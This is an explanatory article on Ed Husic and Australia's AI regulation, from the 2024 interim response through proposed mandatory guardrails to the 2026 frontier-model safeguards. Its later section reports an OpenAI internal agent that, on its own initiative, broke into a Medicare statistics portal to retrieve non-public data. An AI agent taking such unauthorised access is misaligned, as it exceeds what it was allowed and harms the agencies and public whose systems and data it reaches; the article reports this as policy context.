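# Ed Husic and Australia's January 2024 interim response on safe and responsible AI

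## How the interim response came about and what it contains

On 17 January 2024 Ed Husic released the Australian Government's interim response to a public consultation on artificial intelligence (AI) that it had opened the previous June. Husic was Minister for Industry and Science in the Labor government from 1 June 2022 to 12 May 2025. *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) proposed to leave low-risk uses of AI largely alone. For uses in which harm could be difficult or impossible to reverse, the government would consider mandatory guardrails (requirements on those who build or use AI, intended to prevent harm). The government concluded that existing law did not adequately prevent harm from AI, but the response changed no law. The government started some voluntary measures and promised more consultation.

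### Husic's position before 2024

Husic had followed AI for years as a parliamentarian. In March 2023, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Q&A at the Science Meets Parliament National Press Club address, ABC News*, he recalled urging governments just over five years earlier to think about the ethics of AI and to invest in it. Asked whether laws would follow, he warned companies that they could expect a response like the one to the large data breaches at Optus and Medibank in 2022, which were quickly followed by legislation. He said the community would expect governments to step in "if businesses don't get their frameworks right".

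He also brought up Robodebt, the automated scheme that had sent Australians debt notices from the government. In his view, the software worked as designed, and officials failed by giving distressed people nobody to contact. That view places much of the responsibility on whoever uses a system, and the interim response also placed some of it there.

The warning mattered because Australian policy on AI was then mostly voluntary. Information Age reported at the time that Labor had inherited a set of AI Ethics Principles that companies could follow or ignore. The Australian Human Rights Commission had found in 2021 that such frameworks had "limited positive impact" on human rights. But in *Safe and responsible AI*, his June 2023 release from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Husic credited Labor's advocacy for the adoption of the principles.

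### From the expert report to the release

About three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Husic asked the National Science and Technology Council, a panel of senior scientists that advises the prime minister, how generative AI might develop and how governments should respond. Professor Genevieve Bell led the work. The government published the council's report on 1 June 2023 with its own discussion paper. The council thought it "almost impossible to accurately forecast opportunities over the next decade", as quoted in iTnews' *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation*.

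The government asked the public 20 questions in the discussion paper, with answers due by 26 July, according to Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap*. The consultation was later extended to 4 August. The paper left out national security, intellectual property and the effect of AI on jobs, but many people wrote about security anyway. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, complained that the government had not addressed the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it then did in January.

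In between, Husic and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. On 1 November the UK Government (2023) announced that 28 countries and the European Union had agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the risks and opportunities of the most advanced AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit* sets out what Australia agreed to, none of which obliged it to pass a law. Australia affirmed that AI should be "safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". It recognised the importance of working with other governments and with companies on testing the next generation of models, and said it would share expertise with the new AI Safety Institute in Britain. It also backed an annual State of the Science report on frontier AI, with Bronwyn Fox, chief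 scientist of the national science agency CSIRO, on the panel overseeing it.

In the Australian Department of Defence's *Press conference, AI Safety Summit, London* (2023), Husic listed his own worries, which were biased data, discrimination, the effect on workers, and decisions about who gets health care or insurance. He said he was worried that AI-generated disinformation would take over, not that robots would, and he repeated this almost word for word in Canberra in January.

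At the January launch, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Press conference on action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic opened by saying that Australia was trying to "harmonise wherever we can and localise where we should", because the technology crosses borders. When a journalist asked whether the country had fallen behind the European Union, which had agreed on its AI Act the month before, Husic replied that other governments were still working out their rules too. He also said that "the days of self-regulation are gone". The Australian Academy of Science's *Australian Government's interim AI response a sensible first step* (2024) was a warm but measured reaction, as its title suggests.

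### What the consultation can show about public opinion

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted over 500 submissions, 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables. Individuals wrote about a fifth of the submissions, or a little over 100 in a country of roughly 26 million. The department took this as a sign that citizens care about the subject, though it shows only that some do.

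But all of these people chose to take part, and many had a stake, so their responses can't show what share of Australians hold a given opinion. The law firm HSF Kramer (2023) noted a high number of AI industry participants among the respondents, with divergent views. The responses can still reveal problems that specialists know about and officials may not. For example, submitters named at least ten existing legal frameworks that might need updating or clarifying. The responses can also show where interests conflict. Industry groups preferred to amend existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones. Almost all of them agreed that government needed to act, which carries some weight given how far apart they were on other questions.

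The government sometimes claimed more than this. It put the heading "Australians want more to be done" above a passage about submissions, and in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible* Husic said he had heard "loud and clear that Australians want stronger guardrails". A survey is better evidence for such claims, and Piper Alderman's *Australia issues interim response on safe and responsible AI* reports one in which only a third of Australians believed that adequate guardrails were in place. But people who think the present protections are inadequate may still prefer better enforcement of existing laws to a new statute, and the submitters disagreed about which remedy to choose.

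### The regulatory terms

An *ex-ante rule* is a legal duty that applies before harm occurs, such as a requirement that a company test its hiring software for bias before using it. An *ex-post remedy* applies after harm occurs, such as compensation for a rejected applicant who proves discrimination.

*Risk-based regulation* imposes stricter duties on more dangerous uses of AI. A surgical robot might need outside testing and regular audits, while a system for screening parcels might have no requirements. The research centre ADM+S gave this approach qualified support in its *Submission in response to the Discussion Paper on Safe and Responsible AI* (2023). It listed the chance to deal with harm at the design stage "rather than waiting for ex post litigation" among the approach's main potential benefits.

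A *developer* builds an AI system and a *deployer* puts it to use. If a laboratory trains a language model and a bank uses it to run its customer chat, the laboratory is the developer and the bank is the deployer. The government gave fuller definitions eight months later, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). Those definitions also count anyone who adapts a model as a developer, so a bank that retrained the model on its own records would be both developer and deployer.

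A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, as GPT-4 was in 2023. A risk-based approach that classifies AI by use suits such models poorly, because the same model can draft a menu or rank job applicants, and its developer may never learn how it is used. Some submitters raised this limitation. The government responded that it would consider specific obligations for frontier models, and noted that models built overseas can be incorporated into Australian applications.

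### Four lines of action and five principles

The government grouped its next steps under four aims and ended each part with a list of actions. Those lists are the best guide to what it had decided.

| Line of action | Decided | Only to be considered |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm through testing, transparency and accountability | Ask the National AI Centre to develop a voluntary safety standard with industry; begin work with industry on the merits of voluntary labelling and watermarking; set up a temporary expert group | Mandatory guardrails in high-risk settings; a permanent advisory body |
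| Clarifying and strengthening laws | Continue reforms already under way, such as those on privacy, online safety and misinformation | Further changes that submitters had suggested |
| Working internationally | Carry out the Bletchley commitments; keep engaging with other governments | Ways to get more Australian experts into the bodies that write technical standards |
| Maximising the benefits of AI | Continue A$75.7 million of AI funding from the 2023–24 budget | An AI Investment Plan |

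Most of the firm commitments were voluntary, temporary or already in progress. On the largest question, the government promised only to consult on "the case for and the form of" mandatory guardrails, which left open the possibility of having none. In one passage it said it would consider "what" mandatory safeguards were appropriate, and in another "whether" they were. Husic went further at the press conference, speaking of mandatory guardrails "that will be announced this year". Anyone listening to him could reasonably have thought the decision had already been made. The interim response sets out the government's agreed position, so its weaker wording is the safer guide to what the government had committed to.

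Five principles were to guide the work:

- **Risk-based approach:** obligations on developers and deployers depend on the level of risk.
- **Balanced and proportionate:** the government avoids unnecessary burdens and weighs innovation and competition against privacy, security and safety.
- **Collaborative and transparent:** it works openly with experts and the public, and makes rights and duties easy to understand.
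- **A trusted international partner:** it acts consistently with the Bletchley Declaration, on risks from frontier models as well as nearer ones.
- **Community first:** it considers the needs, abilities and social context of all people.

The government did not rank these principles, and they can conflict. An independent test before release protects the people a system will be used to judge, but it also takes the developer time and money. Whether that burden is "unnecessary" depends on how much harm the test prevents, and the principles alone are not enough to decide this.

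### Trust as an economic argument

Husic had an economic case for guardrails as well as a protective one. The government wrote that low public trust in AI "acts as a handbrake on business adoption", in a passage that Campbell (2024) quoted two days after the release in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response*. Husic had used the metaphor differently at Bletchley, where he described people asking for a handbrake to stop the technology when it worked against their interests. He was still using the handbrake phrase in a speech that the Copyright Agency's *Industry Minister* (2024) reported in May.

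The reasoning is roughly that AI raises output in the firms that use it, but many firms, especially smaller ones, do not use it, partly because they or their customers distrust it. On this view, guardrails would make AI safer, which would increase people's trust in it and lead more firms to use it.

Distrust surely holds some firms back, but it is hard to say how many, since the government also listed missing skills, inadequate IT infrastructure, financial barriers and regulatory uncertainty as obstacles, and Husic himself mentioned know-how before trust. Mandatory guardrails would also cover only high-risk settings, while much of what a small business might do with AI, such as invoicing or scheduling, is low-risk and would stay as it was. Rules for surgical robots would encourage firms to use invoicing software only if they made people trust AI more generally, which perhaps they would. Husic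 pointed to medicines and airlines, which keep improving under strict regulation, and that is a fair reply to anyone who thinks rules must stifle innovation. The comparison supports the claim about trust less well, because safety rules cover airliners in general and not just a risky minority of them.

Husic cited a prediction that AI and automation would add as much as A$600 billion a year to Australia's gross domestic product (GDP) by 2030, the top of a range that began at A$170 billion. The Guardian (2024) reported that the response took the number from the consultancy McKinsey. A business lobby also credited McKinsey with the range in evidence quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*.

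The forecast dates from March 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. McKinsey's *Australia's automation opportunity* modelled automation as a whole, including advanced robotics, at slow, middling and fast rates of adoption. The high figures came from the faster scenario, in which automation would also displace 6.5 million full-time-equivalent positions and 5 million workers might have to change profession. Husic quoted the gain but not the displacement, though when a journalist raised jobs he acknowledged a real impact on work and said that predictions varied.

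McKinsey's 2019 figure of A$600 billion was about a quarter of Australia's GDP in 2023. Estimates for AI alone are far smaller. The parliamentary report includes an estimate of up to A$115 billion from generative AI by 2030, or 5% of GDP, and the government itself used a range of A$45 billion to A$115 billion in September 2024. EY's *The economic upside of Artificial Intelligence for Australia* estimates a gain of 2.6 to 3.2% over a decade. These studies don't refute McKinsey's figure, because they measure something narrower, but they are closer to the subject of the interim response. A gain of a few per cent of GDP would still be a good reason to care whether people trust AI, so the A$600 billion figure adds little to the argument, particularly since the government's own scientific advisers had called such forecasts almost impossible.

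## The finding that existing law does not prevent AI harms in time

In the opening summary of its interim response, the Australian Government began its case for guardrails with the claim that "existing laws likely do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". It was more confident in its list of conclusions, where it repeated the sentence without "likely". Both times, it added that more work is needed on how the law responds once harm has occurred.

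A neighbouring sentence changed in the same way. In the summary, the government said regulation "likely" fell short on the known risks of AI, but in the conclusions it dropped "likely" and extended the claim to risks in general, including those from frontier models. In the summary it was reporting what it had heard in the consultation, whereas in the conclusions it relied on a first analysis of submissions, work across government, and international discussions such as those at Bletchley.

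The government did not go through the statutes in the response to show where each would fail. The closest it came was the submitters' list of legal frameworks to update or clarify, which included open questions as well as failures. One open question was whether a person who makes a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording) can be liable for misleading and deceptive conduct. A court might well decide that they can, so "likely" was the better word to use in the finding.

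The government did not restore the hedge. By September 2024 it was writing that the consultation had shown the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for AI's distinct risks, in a passage quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*. The consultation had shown only that many submitters thought so. The government now named some gaps. Many laws are written on the assumption that a human acts and decides, so it is unclear how they divide responsibility between developers and deployers. A person seeking redress may also need to know how a model works, which outsiders often can't find out. But these problems mostly concern what happens after a harm, and the government's claim about prevention had been more definite.

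### The argument and its premises

The government did not set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems act at a speed and scale that was not possible before.
2. Some of the harm they cause cannot be reversed.
3. Existing law acts largely after harm has occurred.
4. So Australia may need ex-ante rules specific to AI.

The government wrote that the speed and scale of AI "uniquely" worsen harm. This is partly right. A prejudiced recruiter can turn away only so many people in a day, while a biased screening model that a hundred employers use can turn away the same kind of applicant at all of them. But "uniquely" is doubtful, because any automated system can repeat a mistake very quickly. The Robodebt scheme raised hundreds of thousands of debts, and it relied on averaging people's annual income across fortnights, which a spreadsheet can do. Machine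 learning adds opacity, which the government also discussed. People whom a "black box" system rejects for a job may be unable to understand or question the decision.

At the January press conference, Husic gave the example of driverless cars, saying that they "don't necessarily work in the way that was promised" and that people expect someone to have considered safety. A road death is irreversible whether a human or software is driving. How permanent a harm is depends mostly on the setting rather than the software, which is a good reason to aim guardrails at high-risk settings. But software can cause harm on a larger scale if one faulty update reaches a whole fleet.

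Cars are an awkward example for the claim that existing law comes too late, because Australia has long required vehicles to meet safety standards before they can be sold. It also requires approval of many medical devices before they reach patients. The government listed vehicles, medical devices, airline safety and financial services as areas with their own rules, and it was already working with the states on a framework for automated vehicles. The example therefore supports rules that apply before harm occurs, but a transport regulator could write such rules without a general law on AI.

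Hiring and firing, which Husic also raised, supports the claim better. Discrimination law mainly lets a rejected applicant complain afterwards, and she may never learn that a model ranked her. Remedies after the fact do prevent some harm, since a company that expects to pay compensation has a reason to test its software first, but that incentive weakens when victims can't tell what happened to them.

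### The Post Office example

Husic's other example was the British Post Office. He told reporters that an "AI model" used there had led to the dismissal of employees, whose treatment the authorities were now having to reconsider.

The software, called Horizon, was a conventional Fujitsu accounting system that the Post Office began installing in 1999 to record sales and balance its branches' accounts. It did not learn from data or predict who might steal, so it was not AI in any usual sense. Bugs made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office trusted Horizon's figures over the word of the people who ran the branches, most of whom were self-employed sub-postmasters. Courts convicted more than 900 of these people in cases that drew on Horizon evidence.

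If Horizon was not AI, a law confined to AI would not have covered it. Independent testing, a duty to disclose known faults, and a fair chance for the accused to challenge the figures might each have helped, and none of these depends on whether the software learns. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise, and the sub-postmasters had little access to such evidence. The example therefore supports earlier duties and clearer accountability, but it counts somewhat against the idea that AI needs its own law.

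A reasonable reply is that a similar scandal involving AI could be harder to expose. Experts could eventually trace Horizon's faults through its code and records, but a model with billions of learned parameters may have no faulty line of code to find. This seems right, though it makes opacity a stronger reason for special rules than speed or scale. Some of the remedy could still apply to all software. The government pointed to proposals it had agreed to after the Robodebt royal commission, for more transparency in automated decisions that use personal information. Those rules would cover a simple formula as well as a neural network.

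### Amending old laws or writing a new one

The government left open whether it would introduce guardrails by amending existing laws or passing a dedicated one. Industry groups preferred amendments and also suggested regulatory guidance. Some consumer and academic groups wanted an AI Act like those being developed in the European Union, Canada and South Korea.

According to the Parliament of Australia, the broadcaster SBS told a Senate inquiry later in 2024 that a separate AI act was unnecessary because it would duplicate existing frameworks. The Financial Services Council objected to more red tape in industries with their own rules. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, also wanted the government to adapt existing laws before regulating any remaining gaps, and said discrimination law already covered new technology. But the Human Rights Law Centre preferred the European model, because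 it makes developers and deployers keep detailed records of their systems and makes AI-generated content identifiable.

Much of the disagreement is about where the gaps are. If AI causes harm mainly within familiar fields such as lending or medicine, the regulator for each field can probably deal with it best. But one general-purpose model may be used in all of those fields at once. Each regulator would then see only the uses in its own field, and nobody would be responsible for checking the model itself. That is probably the best argument for a general law, and it applies most clearly to frontier models.

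### The reforms already under way

The government also relied on changes to other laws that it had already begun. Their record is mixed.

Parliament passed a first set of privacy amendments in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, they are due to require privacy policies to disclose the use of personal information in certain automated decisions. The amendments left out a more preventive proposal, which would require private organisations to assess the privacy risks of high-risk activities beforehand. The government had accepted that proposal in principle and cited it in the interim response.

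Two mandatory industry standards on illegal and harmful online content took effect in December 2024 and cover some generative AI services. The government also planned a digital duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It was still designing the duty in July 2026, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call from inside* (2026).

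The government withdrew the misinformation bill in November 2024 because it could not get enough votes in the Senate. This left a gap in the law on misinformation, a harm that Husic himself feared.

The government mainly refused to weaken copyright law. In 2025 it rejected a Tech Council of Australia proposal for an exemption that would let companies train models on local data, as ABC News (2026) reported. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised laws to protect creative copyright, according to The Jakarta Post's *Australian PM says to enact laws to govern AI* (2026).

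### From the Senate inquiry to the National AI Plan

In its November 2024 report, the Senate committee on adopting AI sided with those who wanted a new law, recommending dedicated legislation for high-risk uses across the whole economy. The committee thought that adapting existing frameworks one at a time would produce inconsistent rules, and that some rights would "fall through the cracks" while parliament dealt with others. Parliament would also have to keep revising many separate statutes as the technology changed. The committee accepted that an AI Act could duplicate existing duties, but thought better coordination justified that risk.

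It also argued that such an act would fit with what other governments were doing or intended to do, and named the European Union, Canada, Britain and the United States. This argument weakened in January 2025, when Canada's bill lapsed and President Donald Trump revoked the American executive order on AI safety. The argument about gaps between laws still holds because it does not depend on what other countries do.

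As minister, Husic said he was keeping "a very open mind" about the form of regulation. He lost his place in the ministry after the May 2025 election, in a factional deal within the Labor Party. Soon afterwards, he told a conference that Australia should have "at least our own AI Act", to give the public confidence. He thought it should happen in that term of parliament but was not sure it would. InnovationAus' *Treasury hard heads holding back tech sector* noted that his own two-year consultation had yet to deliver anything enforceable.

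An interviewer put the same point to Husic's successor, Tim Ayres, who was new to the job. Ayres said the law might have to change, but he also stressed that existing regulators needed to become more capable, for example in dealing with scams and harmful financial products.

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended in 2024 against rules stricter than those overseas or inconsistent with them, according to evidence to the Senate inquiry. In an interim report in August 2025, it advised the government to pause work on mandatory guardrails until the review of gaps in existing law was finished. The commission thought that existing laws could deal with many of the harms, with amendments if necessary, and that badly designed rules could discourage investment and adoption. It regarded AI-specific rules as a last resort.

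In effect, the commission was asking for the audit that the government had not published in January 2024. It is sensible to find out what the law already covers before adding to it. But such a pause can last as long as the reviews do, leaving people harmed in the meantime with only the remedies that the government had called inadequate.

The government published its National AI Plan in December 2025 and dropped the mandatory guardrails. According to ABC News, the government treated existing laws as the best way to deal with the risks of AI in the plan, and gave Australia's "robust privacy protections" as an example. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, told the broadcaster that privacy law was "dangerously out of date" because most of it was written before the internet.

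Ayres defended the decision by saying that existing legislation gives enough protection when regulators enforce it properly. He also doubted that an act written in 2026 would be adequate for 2027, "let alone 2030". This second argument works against a detailed statute that lists particular technologies, but less well against a general duty to test a system before using it on people, which need not mention any technology. It also applies more strongly to older laws such as the Privacy Act, which dates from 1988. Regulators would find it hard to enforce a duty to prevent harm where the law does not contain one, and the government had identified that gap in 2024.

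### Husic's criticism and the July 2026 framework

Husic gave a different explanation for the change of course in June 2026, when he told the ABC's Four Corners program that the government had put regulation in the "too hard" basket and "blinked in the face of Donald Trump". He said that Australia was already under attack from Trump and Elon Musk over its social media laws, and that the government decided to avoid another fight. He called the result a 180-degree turn.

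Ayres denied that the Trump administration had influenced the decision to drop the guardrails. He pointed out that Australia had set up an AI Safety Institute and restricted social media for under-16s. The restriction shows at least that the government was willing to regulate large technology companies. Husic had been out of the ministry for about seven months when the plan appeared, so his account of the government's motives may be partly inference. The Productivity Commission's advice had also given ministers a domestic reason to drop the guardrails. American pressure could still have made that advice more welcome, but the public evidence does not settle whether it did.

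By then the government's position was shifting again. On 10 July 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney noted in *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026) that Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and the digital economy, had indicated that the government was considering new regulatory powers and stronger enforcement. Five days later Albanese announced an Office of AI within his own department to coordinate new Australian standards on AI and its effects on energy, copyright, productivity, education and labour rights. He called this the first single national framework of its kind in the world, and said it would attract investors by making approvals quicker and clearer.

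Husic was critical again, and the SBS News headline about the announcement quoted the words "doomed to failure" from inside Labor. Middleton (2026), in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, describes a split among others in the party, with one group wanting minimal regulation and legal exemptions to attract frontier AI companies and another much more wary of the technology.

The government's answer was that it did not have to choose between regulation and opportunity. Charlton told Middleton that the two were "fused", because Australia would get the benefits of AI only if it could guarantee safety and public confidence. Husic had made a similar argument about trust in January 2024. This is a reason to regulate, but it does not help much in choosing between an AI Act and better enforcement of existing laws.

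Albanese returned to the idea of acting before harm occurs. He said Australia could not wait until companies had built whatever they wanted and then try to reopen negotiations, and he cited social media as a technology that governments had acted on too late. But the laws he promised that day concerned copyright and data centres' use of power and water. They would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring model. In November 2026, the government had a broader plan for a dedicated regulator and significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

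## Mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings

In January 2024 the Australian Government promised only to consult on mandatory guardrails. It would try to use existing mandatory rules in high-risk settings that already had them. But Husic had told reporters to expect an announcement that year, so they pressed him for a date.

### Husic's answers on timing

At the January press conference, Husic said he wanted the work to happen "this year and as quickly as possible", but he declined to set a deadline because the work was complex, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources transcript. A reporter asked whether anyone had started drafting a law. Husic replied that he was setting up an expert group to begin sketching the guardrails. When another reporter assumed that legislation would slip into 2025, he said he had never suggested that. At the end, he was asked to name a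 month and said he did not want to restrict the experts.

David Coleman, the opposition's communications spokesman, correctly complained that there was no timetable. The interim response gave no date for the next consultation, a decision or a bill. Husic had promised only an announcement in 2024, which he could fulfil by announcing proposals. It was reasonable not to fix a date for a law whose scope was unsettled, but the government could have set one for the next consultation with little downside.

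### Defining high risk

The government described three ways of deciding which uses of AI are high-risk, and did not choose between them.

In its discussion paper, the government had proposed looking for impacts that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual". Its examples were surgical robots and the real-time decisions of self-driving cars, both of which can kill people. Hiring fits this test less well. An employer can reconsider or compensate a rejected applicant, so the harm may be reversible, and it becomes systemic only if many employers use similar software. The test covers how far a harm spreads and how long it lasts, but not how severe it is. Taken literally, it would include a trivial mistake that nobody can undo.

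The European Union's AI Act lists particular uses, including certain critical infrastructure, medical devices, law enforcement, border control, biometric identification, emotion recognition, and systems that decide who gets into a school or a job. A company that makes hiring software can quickly see that it is covered. But legislators have to foresee each use, and a fairly harmless tool may fall within a listed field.

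Canada's bill left the definition of a "high-impact system" to later regulations. Companion documents gave principles for deciding which systems qualify, such as how severely a system might harm someone's safety or rights. Principles can cover uses nobody has thought of yet, but companies may have to guess how a regulator will apply them.

The government had some good reasons to wait. Neither foreign law was final, and Husic wanted the expert group to advise on the definition of high risk. Submitters disagreed about that definition and about who should apply it. Some warned that companies would underestimate their own risks and that Australia had no suitable regulator to check them. But until the government settled the definition, a business that supported guardrails could not know whether they would apply to it.

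### Legitimate uses, bans and frontier models

The government repeatedly limited its proposal to "legitimate" high-risk settings but did not define "legitimate". The word seems to mean lawful uses that could still do serious harm, such as medical diagnosis or recruitment. That would exclude scams and the production of child sexual abuse material, which other laws already forbid. A duty to test a product for safety also makes little sense for someone who intends harm.

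Submitters suggested banning some lawful uses of AI, such as behavioural manipulation, social scoring and large-scale real-time facial recognition. The government reported these suggestions without taking a side, and Husic said he would respond if the experts advised a ban. The government would need to decide whether to ban such systems before writing guardrails for them, because a rule on how to test a social scoring system implies that running one is allowed.

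The government also left open what to do about frontier models, which can be used in many settings. Many submitters wanted ex-ante rules for them as well as for high-risk uses. The government proposed none, and its formal promise to consult mentioned only high-risk settings.

### The duties in a hiring example

The government grouped the possible duties under testing, transparency and accountability. If a hospital shortlists nurses using a software company's tool for ranking job applicants, the company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. The government did not say how it would divide the duties between developers and deployers, though each could do some things the other could not.

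Testing guardrails might require the company to check, before selling the hiring tool, whether it ranks equally qualified men and women differently, and to let an independent expert repeat the check. The company might also have to report security weaknesses that could expose applicants' records. The hospital would have to monitor the tool's rankings, since the hospital's applicants may differ from the people in the company's tests. Regular audits should reveal whether the tool keeps placing older nurses at the bottom.

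**Transparency.** The company might have to publish what the tool can and can't do, which uses are inappropriate, and what data it trained the model on. It might also have to share its test results, because the hospital would need them to judge whether the tool suited nursing jobs. The hospital would have to tell applicants it was using AI.

**Accountability.** Both organisations might have to name someone responsible for AI safety. They might also have to train staff, so that the hospital's recruiters knew when to doubt a ranking. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources added "possible forms of certification" in its news release, which could let the hospital buy a tool someone else had already checked.

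These duties would make a biased ranking less likely but would do little for a nurse whom the tool had already rejected. Submitters had proposed human oversight at critical points in a decision, but the government's list included neither that nor a right to appeal.

### The expert group and the September 2024 proposals

The department set up a temporary expert group in 2024 to advise on the guardrails. Its members had expertise in law, ethics, technology and First Nations values. Husic had said in January that choosing the members would be difficult, after a reporter pointed out that some newer companies suspected larger ones of welcoming regulation to entrench their position. He agreed that the rules should not protect companies that had entered the market first.

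In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten mandatory guardrails in a paper that drew on the group's advice. The department argued that few rules governed how AI was developed, while gene technology and nuclear technology already had such rules. The duties would fall on whoever in the supply chain could best prevent harm to people.

At the launch, Husic said organisations would have to assess their risks and plan how to manage them, test their systems, share information about the process, and make it clear when people were dealing with AI (*Press conference on AI guardrails policy*). A person would have to be able to take over from the system. Husic also wanted people to be able to appeal a harmful decision or have it reviewed. This was an improvement on the January list because it would give the rejected nurse a way to challenge the ranking.

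One of the department's two proposed categories of high-risk AI covered systems with known or foreseeable uses, which regulators would judge by a set of principles. This was closer to Canada's approach than to the European list. Husic called hiring a "simple example" of high risk and also included AI that interacts with children.

The other category was general-purpose AI, which got its own definition. This addressed a gap the government had left in January, but it could also cover many low-risk uses. One solution would be to place duties on the model's developer rather than on every business that used it.

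The department offered three ways to put the guardrails into law:

- **Domain by domain:** parliament would add the guardrails to existing laws, so rules on hiring software might go into employment or discrimination law.
- **Framework legislation:** parliament would pass one law to set up the guardrails, and amend existing laws to work with it.
- **An AI Act:** a single new law would apply the guardrails across the whole economy.

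### Why Husic left without a law

Husic (2024), in *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, gave the public four weeks to comment, until 4 October. Reporters again asked when the guardrails would start and whether companies would face fines. He wanted an enforceable framework but left penalties to the consultation and gave no starting date.

Parliament did not pass a law imposing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings before Husic left office in May 2025. The Therapeutic Goods Administration's review *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), published that July, still described the guardrails as "proposed".

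The reasons are only partly documented. Husic had said in September that the method of introducing the guardrails involved "complexity that we've got to work through". After the consultation closed, he had about seven months to choose one of three quite different options and get a bill drafted and passed. That was a short time, but the government had taken most of 2024 to reach that stage. It is unclear whether he mainly lacked time or support from other ministers. When he later said the government had "blinked", he was referring to its change of course after he had gone.

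The Productivity Commission then advised a pause, and the government dropped the guardrails in its December 2025 National AI Plan. The opposition had revived its complaint about delay in November 2025, when the government announced an AI Safety Institute. Alex Hawke, the shadow industry minister, said the institute did not make up for Labor's "dithering", in remarks accompanying Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute*.

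### The Medicare breach

An incident in June 2026 revived discussion of mandatory rules. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks on its own, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

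Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, the date Albanese gave. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the next day, and Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

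OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Albanese described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". White described it in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* as the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent accessing a government website without human instruction.

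The guardrails the government had in mind in January 2024 might not have applied to OpenAI's agent. Research into medical spending is not an obvious high-risk use, and OpenAI was running the agent internally; no Australian organisation had deployed it. Rules for developers of frontier models would have been more relevant, but the government had left those for later.

### The November 2026 safeguards

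On 10 November 2026, Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for frontier AI companies operating in Australia and a regulator to enforce them with significant penalties. The government defines these companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models (EconoTimes, *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*, 2026). The six requirements in the table follow the list in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026).

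| November 2026 requirement | Closest item in January 2024 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment | Cyber security of AI systems | Explicitly covers every stage |
| Identify and reduce major risks from models | Testing and ongoing monitoring | Companies must also act on what they find |
| Notify the government of cybersecurity incidents | Reporting of security vulnerabilities | Covers actual breaches as well as weaknesses that might allow one |
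| Allow independent evaluation of models | External testing, possibly by independent experts | Few differences in substance |
| Publish and maintain safety and security frameworks | Public reporting on capabilities and limitations; named safety roles | Concerns how the company manages risk more than what its product can do |
| Respond to changes in standards and rules | None | New |

The 2026 plan is stronger on enforcement, since the government had named no regulator or penalties in January 2024. But the six requirements do not include telling people when an organisation is using AI, labelling content, disclosing training data or training staff. They also apply only to a small group of developers, while the earlier proposal included deployers. A hospital that used a biased hiring tool would have no duties under the six requirements, and the tool's maker would have none unless it also built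 frontier models.

A duty to notify the government would have addressed only part of the delay over Medicare. OpenAI had recorded the breach at least 29 days before it sent the email, and a legal deadline could have shortened that period. But nearly eight weeks had passed between the breach and the date by which OpenAI had recorded it. Security controls and monitoring would matter more for that earlier period, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. The government would also need a better place to receive reports than an inbox that, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), staff checked once a day.

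The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations. A year earlier, Michael Noetel, a researcher at the University of Queensland, had told Information Age that the institute would have to attract skilled staff and negotiate with companies for access to their models. A legal requirement would make access easier to get, but the institute would still need skilled staff. In November, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the plan.

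The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review that it had commissioned after the breach. One of them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), was to consider mandatory reporting of "misaligned behavior", which could cover a model that acted against its developer's intentions without breaching anyone's security. Information Age reported that the reviewers also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company could commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This could address the problem that a model can't itself be guilty of a crime. But the recommendation that the government accepted on criminal law was only to consider options for changing it, so the offence may never become law.

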